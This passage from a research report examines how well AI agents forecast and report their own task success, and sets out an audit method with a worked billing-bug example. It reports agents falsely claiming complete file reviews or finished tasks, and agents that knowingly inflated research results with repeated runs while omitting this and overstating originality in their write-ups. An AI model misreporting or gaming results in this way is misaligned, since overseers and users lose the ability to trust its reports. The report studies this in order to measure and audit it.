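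Early evidence from their attempts helped the Sonnet models predict which tasks they would complete. Their confidence rose quickly on those tasks and slowly on the ones they would fail. But confidence on the failing tasks kept rising, and in the later steps the models distinguished the two groups less well than they had at the start. Several Sonnet models then distinguished them significantly better when the prompt asked them to reflect on the submitted patch.

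Confidence rose during the work for Barkan's Claude models and fell for Kaddour's. The studies used different Claude models, and the SWE-bench Pro tasks may have been harder. Also, Barkan's agents judged their own work as they did it, whereas Kaddour's forecasters read another session's unfinished work and looked for signs of confusion. Running both versions on the same tasks would show how much this difference matters, but nobody has done so.

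For some kinds of work, attempting the task corrects the claim. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five open-weight models answered difficult questions, most of which required long web searches, and stated their confidence at every step. At the last step, their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. The AUROC was no higher than 0.60 halfway through and was still below 0.70 when 90% of the steps were done.

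Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to how often the agents changed approach. On BrowseComp, one of the three sets of questions, agents explicitly changed approach at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different combinations of clues. It then found a promising biography and finished with the right answer at 95% confidence. The earlier estimates were based on searches the agent had abandoned, so they provided little information about the result.

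The results probably differ from those for software because the agent could check its answer against the clues. If the headmaster it found had never been an ambassador, it would have had a clear reason to doubt its answer. An agent can't check a reasonable-looking patch in this way unless it can run a test. The comparison is loose because the models and methods also differ, however, and an AUROC of 0.85 doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high overall. For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and then using its final confidence to decide whether to start again, which worked better in their experiments than intervening halfway.

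### What newer agents report when they finish

The coding studies by Kaddour and Barkan tested models from 2025 or earlier. Evidence on models from 2026 comes mostly from agents' accounts of finished work.

In a preliminary study for AgentTime, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents that had just rebuilt a program from scratch to score their own work from 0 to 100, then compared those scores with hidden test results. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20 points, and their scores had little relation to how well they had done. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to overrate itself, with some scores in the mid-90s for programs that earned less than 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work by at least 10 points.

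Opus 5's modest estimates may not mean that it judges its work better. Its programs scored 96.8% on these tasks, and it gave itself 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. An agent that habitually guesses in the 80s will look underconfident when its work is excellent and overconfident when its work is mediocre. The worst failure, an attempt to rebuild the programming language PHP, fits this explanation. Opus 5 and Sol both recognized that the work had gone badly, but they still guessed about 70% when the true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

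An agent can't see hidden tests, so some error in these scores is excusable. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested claims the agent could have checked against its own record. They asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as a billing service's code or a set of mathematical proofs, and report what they had covered. The files all fit within each model's context window. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

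The agents missed at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. Of those reviews, 80% were misleading because the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. The table shows results for three of the models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Covered every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
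| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file. Some agents had handed part of the reading to other agents, so the main agent may not always have had information about what remained unread. But when the researchers required delegation in a separate test, coverage improved, and most of the reviews that were incomplete were still misleading.

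The problem persists in the latest models. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra controlled robots on 30 tasks, such as inserting a graphics card or finding a fake coin with a balance. The agents had to decide for themselves when a task was complete, and they frequently declared success even though the failure was observable.

Research reports can mislead even when most of their sentences are true. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, after an adjustment for how much Sol's method slowed training, and Fable achieved none.

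Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. The records show that both recognized this would inflate the results. Fable described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also presented their methods as more original than they were. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the published method, had similar faults. GPT-6 Astra based its method partly on the published one without attribution, and Fable 5.1 presented a change that contributed little to its score as its main innovation.

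These results don't show what probability the agents would have given if asked, because a final report is not a forecast. Fable's notes about its extra runs suggest that an agent can have an accurate view of its results and still write a flattering report. An auditor who wants a judgment after the work should therefore ask for a probability directly rather than infer one from the tone of the final report.

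### Why an attempt can leave the claim unchanged

An agent repairs the faults it notices, so those left in its finished work are mostly ones it missed. If it doesn't know the correct name of a Chromium setting, it will write the wrong name and see nothing wrong on rereading. Another session of the same model is likely to lack the same knowledge. This would explain why an agent's confidence can be high when it finishes and still be a poor guide to whether the work is correct. If so, a reviewer with different knowledge, or one that can run tests, should do better than one that only rereads the patch.

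How the reviewer searches also matters. Kaddour and colleagues observed that the standard reviewers listed a patch's good features and rarely tried to show that it was wrong. The line added in the OpenLibrary patch matched the code around it, so a reviewer looking for confirmation could stop there. The fault was in a function the patch didn't touch, and only a reviewer who asked what else had to change would find it.

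*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' closing claims with the final state of the system they had worked on. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, 75.8% of the failures by agents that explicitly signaled completion were false reports of success. Some of those agents had only looked up information in the apps before claiming to have finished. Language models acting as judges tended to accept confident closing language as evidence that the work was complete.

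Sometimes the environment gives no sign of failure. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent that wrote code to run operations in business software. The software returned an error if the code contained a wrong field name, so the agent could correct it, but the code ran normally when the agent made a poor business decision or broke a company policy. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was good, mediocre or wrong. The paper suggests that training on programming tasks teaches agents to treat code that runs as a finished task.

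Even when an attempt changes an agent's judgment, the change usually ends with the conversation. The model's weights stay the same, so an agent that fails ten repairs in one conversation starts the next without any record of them unless the software supplies one. The models in the contract experiment could become more cautious because their context still contained all their earlier results. However, such a record does not guarantee better forecasts. The models that Variengien allowed to test themselves barely changed their estimates, and a list of past results hardly improved the exam forecasts in Blandfort and Pawar's study.

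The record also has to contain verified outcomes. If the software saves the agent's closing reports instead, an agent that falsely reported ten successes will start its next task with apparent evidence that it never fails.

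## How to run an audit, with a worked example

To build a record of verified outcomes, an auditor has to collect the model's claims and its results without letting either one affect the other. The order of the steps helps with this:

1. Write the specification and freeze it.
2. Ask the general question, with no task specified.
3. Ask for a probability on each task, in a fresh conversation.
4. Run the attempts in separate sessions.
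5. Score the attempts and read the records of the runs.
6. Change one condition and repeat steps 3 to 5.
7. Repeat the forecasts with reworded questions and with the generic-subject control.

Official guidance covers the specification, the attempts and the scoring much better than the forecasts. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that the US draft guide to automated evaluation doesn't tell evaluators to collect an agent's own confidence. A later draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), covers agents and describes a four-stage method for building tests around an organization's own goals.

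### Writing and freezing the specification

Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) adapted a method for designing school exams into one for designing language model benchmarks, called Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design (ECBD). The designer first decides who will use the results and for what, then works through five modules. The last column applies the modules to an audit of bug repairs.

| Module | What it settles | In the audit |
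|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the test should measure | Repairing bugs without a programmer's help |
| Content | The pool of possible items | All bugs reported last year |
| Adaptation | How the model receives each item | Harness, tools, instructions, budget |
| Assembly | Which items go into the test | Fifty bugs drawn at random |
| Evidence | How to score each item and combine the scores | Acceptance tests, success rate, Brier score |

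For each module, the designer has to describe the choice, justify it and support it with evidence. Liu and colleagues found that the papers introducing three well-known benchmarks described their choices more often than they justified them or supported them with evidence. HELM, for example, reuses a set of yes-or-no questions to measure social bias, among other things, without explaining why those questions would reveal it. An auditor can make the same mistake by picking the bugs that have good tests, since those may be easier to repair than the rest.

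Freezing the specification stops the auditor from adjusting it to suit the results. An auditor who has just seen six failures can easily find a reason to call two of the tasks unfair. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes that evaluators register a plan before they start. They may still change the plan if they record each change and the reason for it.

An auditor who wants to improve the prompts first needs separate tasks for that. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. Those shares suit an evaluator who is searching for the best prompt. In an audit of 100 tasks, they would leave about 25 for the final test, and a success rate of 40% on 25 tasks has a 95% interval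 of roughly 23% to 59%. An auditor who already knows which prompt the agent will receive should keep most of the tasks for the final test.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists details that are easy to leave out of the written conditions, such as the temperature (how randomly the model picks its words), the reasoning setting, the maximum number of steps and the error messages the agent sees. NAAIMES adds the company that runs the model, because different companies can offer the same model with different context lengths.

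### Asking, running and scoring

The auditor asks the general question first because the later questions contain information that can affect the answer. Once a model has read ten bug reports, its answer to "How good are you at fixing bugs?" is partly about those ten reports.

Each forecast needs a fresh conversation so that the model can't repeat its previous number. The attempt also needs its own conversation, because asking a model about a task can change how it does the task, as Cheng and colleagues found with tool calls. Asking about the chance of success also hints that the conversation is a test, and NAAIMES warns that models may behave differently when they notice such hints.

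The auditor also has to decide whether the attempts should show the agent's usual performance or its best. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is for evaluators who want the best, and its checklist calls for a baseline, a pilot study and reports of both failed and successful methods. The institute says good elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. An audit can use either standard, but if the auditor improves the harness after collecting the model's forecasts, the model has to make new ones, because the old ones were about a weaker agent.

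Scoring errors do more damage in an audit than in an ordinary test. If an agent is confident and right but the answer key is wrong, the agent looks overconfident. The Princeton researchers found such errors in tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark. When they kept only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent's score for predicting success improved.

The forecasts can help find these errors. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, compared how hard tasks were predicted to be with how hard they were. If a task is unexpectedly hard, the task or its grader may be broken. If it is unexpectedly easy, the model may have already seen the material. An auditor can likewise recheck the tasks where the forecast was furthest from the result. These checks have to include surprising successes, because correcting only the unfair failures would inflate the success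 rate.

By reading the records, an auditor can also tell refusals from failed attempts, which have different implications for a claim about ability. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends asking the organizations that will use an agent which kinds of run count as failures, since they know what risks they can accept.

### Changing the conditions and the question

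If the auditor changes the tools and the time limit together, nobody can tell which one changed the forecast. With two versions of each of the six parts of a specification, there are 64 combinations, and testing them all on ten tasks with five runs each takes 3,200 attempts. Testing only a baseline and six single changes takes 350, but it misses effects that depend on two conditions at once, such as a slow test suite that helps only if the agent has time to run it.

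The auditor should reword both the forecast question and the instructions for the attempts, to see how much of a change comes from the particular words. The Princeton researchers report that agents often cope with real faults, such as a service that times out, but fail when someone phrases the same request differently.

The generic-subject control tests whether a good forecast reflects self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar say that most of the positive correlations they first found failed at least one of their controls. They registered their main claims before scoring the final test, and three of the expected outcomes did not hold up.

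### Ten bugs in a billing program

This example is invented. A company wants an agent to repair ten bugs in its billing software. Six of them involve an outside payment service that the agent can't reach. The auditor asks for forecasts in three ways:

- The vague question gives the title of the bug and asks how likely the model is to fix it.
- Specification A adds the bug report and the conditions. The agent may read and run the code, has thirty minutes and one attempt, and must pass the company's acceptance tests. It can't reach the payment service, which some of the bugs involve.
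- Specification B is the same, except that it says for each bug whether the payment service is involved.

The agent tries to repair all ten bugs under A and again under B, and succeeds on the same four each time. The table compares all three sets of forecasts with those results.

| | Vague question | Specification A | Specification B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the four successes | 90% | 60% | 90% |
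| Forecast for the six failures | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Overconfidence | 50 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Calibration error | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Brier score | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The Brier scores come from these sums:

vague: (4 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.49

A: (4 × 0.4² + 6 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.28

B: (4 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.4²) / 10 = 0.10

Specification A lowered the model's confidence but gave it no information about which bugs were hard. A constant forecast of 40%, the true success rate, would have scored 0.24, slightly better than A. The forecasts under specification B were as overconfident as those under A and had a worse calibration error, because the model forecast 40% for six bugs, none of which the agent repaired, but only B's forecasts separated the bugs the agent could repair from the others.

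Suppose each repair earns the company $1 and each failure costs it $1, so it should start any task with a forecast above 50%. Under A it starts all ten tasks and loses $2. Under B it starts four and earns $4. An auditor who reported only overconfidence would rate the two specifications equal, and one who reported only calibration error would prefer A.

The auditor then repeats B, this time asking about "a capable AI agent", and gets 85% for the four successes and 45% for the six failures. The AUROC is 1.00 again. The note about the payment service is enough to explain the separation, so B gives no evidence that the model knows its own skill.

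If the grader had wrongly failed one of the four good repairs, the success rate would have dropped from 40% to 30%, and B's Brier score would have risen from 0.10 to 0.18.

### Why the audit has to measure both

Someone who asks a vague question will probably give the agent vague instructions too. The auditor therefore runs the ten bugs again, telling the agent only to fix the bug described in the report. It repairs three, but the fourth repair fails because the auditor didn't tell it that invoices in an old format still have to work.

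| | Mean forecast | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague question, vague instructions | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| Specification A or B | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

The gap between the claim and the result shrinks by 40 points, and the reduction has two parts:

reduction in gap = fall in forecast + rise in success rate = 30 + 10 = 40 points

If the auditor had run the attempts only under the full specification, they would have measured the first gap as 50 points and attributed the whole improvement to the model's more modest claim. The company would not have learned that adding a sentence about old invoices led to one more repair.

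Reporting only the gap would be worse, because very different results can produce the same gap. Another specification could also reduce it to 20 points by leaving the forecast at 90% and raising the success rate to 70%, which would give the company seven repairs instead of four. A third could produce the same gap by lowering the forecast to 40% and the success rate to 20%, making the agent less useful than it was with vague instructions.

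### How many tasks are enough

Ten tasks are too few for most of these conclusions. Four successes in ten give a 95% interval of about 17% to 69% for the true success rate. That range includes 60%, so the 20 points of overconfidence could be due to chance. With 40 successes in 100 tasks, the interval would be about 31% to 50%, and the overconfidence would be clear.

The improvement from three repairs to four is a difference of one bug. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the repair rate from 30% to 40%, the auditor would need about 350 attempts under each set of instructions if the two sets used different tasks. Using the same tasks for both usually reduces that number.

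The perfect separation under B is stronger evidence, even with ten tasks. A model that gave its four high forecasts at random would pick exactly the four successes once in 210 times. That figure assumes the auditor had planned to test B. An auditor who tried twenty specifications and kept the best would see a perfect separation by chance about 9% of the time, if the tries were independent. This is another reason to tune on separate tasks.

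More runs of the same tasks can't fully replace more tasks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Running each of the ten bugs fifty times would give a precise estimate of how the agent does on those ten, but the company wants to know how it will do on next month's bugs, and for that it still has a sample of ten.

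Repeated runs show whether failures are predictable. In NIST's analysis, models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments are valid. A model tended to get the same table question right or wrong each time, but its results on the arguments varied more from run to run. A forecast made before the work can help more with failures like those on the table questions, because they depend more on the question than on the run.

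Cost limits how much an auditor can test. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent's run through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average. Running each task five times, as the Princeton researchers do, under each of two sets of instructions would cost $3,500 to $5,000. Asking a model to forecast its results without attempting the tasks is cheap by comparison, so the auditor can reword the question many times.

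### Questions that influence the answer

The prompt "You are an expert programmer. How confident are you that you can fix this?" encourages a high estimate, and a warning about serious mistakes encourages a low one. The bug-finding prompt that Kaddour and colleagues used lowered GPT's forecasts almost equally for good and bad patches. A neutral question would be "What is the probability that one attempt under these conditions passes the tests?"

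Asking a model about "you" rather than about AI agents in general can also change its answer. On six tests of harmful conduct, the models in Blandfort and Pawar's study predicted rates for themselves 15 points lower than for agents in general when they saw only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, and it concerns conduct rather than ability. Still, an auditor who asks about a dangerous ability should expect a similar bias toward the more flattering answer and ask the question both ways.

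Hidden reasoning can let a model solve a short task before forecasting whether it will succeed, so Barkan and colleagues turned it off. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, reasoning improved the forecasts from exact items for two of three leading models. It also improved their forecasts about AI agents in general, which suggests that the models worked on the items rather than drew on knowledge of themselves.

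Turning reasoning off also has a drawback, because the forecast then comes from a different set-up from the one that does the work. It can also affect whether the model answers. Claude Sonnet 5 refused one of the questions about harmful conduct with reasoning off but answered it with reasoning on. For short tasks, the auditor can ask with reasoning on and off, and record how much the model wrote before each forecast. For an hour-long repair that depends on running code, the model is unlikely to finish the work during a brief period of reasoning, so leaving reasoning on is less of a problem.

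A specification can also be so detailed that it gives away the solution. Specification B avoids this because it includes only information the user would have when handing over the job. The company knows which bugs involve its payment service before anyone repairs them, but it wouldn't know which line is at fault. To keep such details out, the auditor can have someone who hasn't seen the solution write the specification. If adding a sentence makes a much weaker model succeed too, that sentence may be giving away much of the solution.

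### Whether to ask the model at all

When similar models have a record on the same tasks, an auditor should use it and could skip the model's own forecasts. On exam subjects, as described earlier, other models' scores predict a model's results far better than its forecasts do. Blandfort and Pawar also measured how well the forecasts predicted what those scores left unexplained. Across all their evaluations, the correlation was only +0.12 (95% interval +0.05 to +0.20), and the gain came mainly from tests of demographic bias and of giving in to pressure, which measure conduct.

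The company's ten bugs have no such record because no other model has tried them, and most private work is like this. In such cases, Blandfort and Pawar suggest asking a model about AI agents in general rather than about itself. The forecasts are about as accurate and less biased, and the approach doesn't assume the model has special knowledge of itself.

It is also possible to predict results on new tasks without asking the agent anything. Ge and colleagues use a formula from the study of exams:

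P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + h − d))

Here m is the ability of the model, h the contribution of the harness and d the difficulty of the task. If m + h equals d, the chance of success is 50%, and if m + h is one unit higher than d, the chance is 73%. The abilities come from past results. For a task that nobody has tried, a statistical model estimates d from features such as the problem statement and the code. On all four coding benchmarks, this method beat a baseline that gave each agent its average success rate on every task. But the features also included the tests and the human solution, and a company that hasn't fixed a bug yet has no solution to supply.

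Krsteski and Meyer tried a similar approach on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, without running any agent on the tasks they were predicting. When their method had data on other tasks from the same benchmark, its ranking of tasks by difficulty correlated at 0.40 with the actual ranking. On a benchmark it had no data from, the correlation fell to 0.23, compared with 0.10 for a method that used only the length of the text. So outside prediction works for new tasks, but only weakly for new kinds of task.

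They also show that a high AUROC can be misleading. When results from many agents are pooled, a predictor that rates every task as equally hard still gets 0.715, because it rates strong agents above weak ones. For a single agent, the same predictor would get 0.50. Neither study compared its predictions with the agents' own forecasts, so nobody knows which would do better on the billing bugs. An auditor can find out by recording both and checking whether including the agent's forecast makes the predictions more accurate.

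Forecasts made during the work need a simple baseline too. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, a small agent did simulated household tasks and stated its confidence at each step. Its confidence distinguished good attempts from bad ones at the same task with an AUROC of 0.65 on each of two sets of tasks. A rule based only on the number of steps taken, which gave early steps higher confidence than late ones, scored 0.75 and 0.68. Presumably the rule works because successful attempts end sooner.

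A model's forecasts are worth auditing even when something else predicts better, because users will still hear the model's claims and some agents will act on them when deciding whether to ask for help. The company needs to know how far to trust the model's "90%", and it can't learn that from other models' results.

### Letting a model propose the tasks

Writing good test tasks is slow, and people may not think of the ones that would reveal an unexpected weakness. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had a "scientist" model invent tasks for a "subject" model, which could be the same model. The scientist writes a task with its instructions and a scoring rule, discards it if it is too similar to earlier ones, and otherwise tests the subject on it several times.

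With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each. In one task, GPT-4o had to reverse the words in a sentence, capitalize them and replace "dog" with "cat", but it did not replace "dog". Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores mostly matched the reviewers' scores, but they were slightly too high and less reliable on very difficult tasks.

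One of the paper's examples shows why people need to check the tasks. The task is to find a solid that matches three drawings, but the solid seems to be seven units tall in the front view and five in the side view. GPT-4o described a pyramid three units high with a total height of five, and the paper presents this as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

These tasks can't replace a sample of the user's own work. The scientist adjusts the difficulty to what the subject can already do, so the success rate partly reflects the scientist's choices. A model that writes its own test may also leave out the same things it overlooks when it works. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the scientist, it proposed more unusual and interdisciplinary tasks for GPT-4o than GPT-4o had proposed for itself. All the tasks were also single exchanges of text, with no tools or long jobs.

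Lu and colleagues recommend the method as an addition to existing tests. An auditor can use it before freezing the specification. A model other than the one being audited can propose candidate tasks, and a person can discard the faulty ones and write down the conditions for the rest. The auditor should report results on these tasks separately from results on the company's own bugs, because only the bugs are a sample of the work the agent will do.
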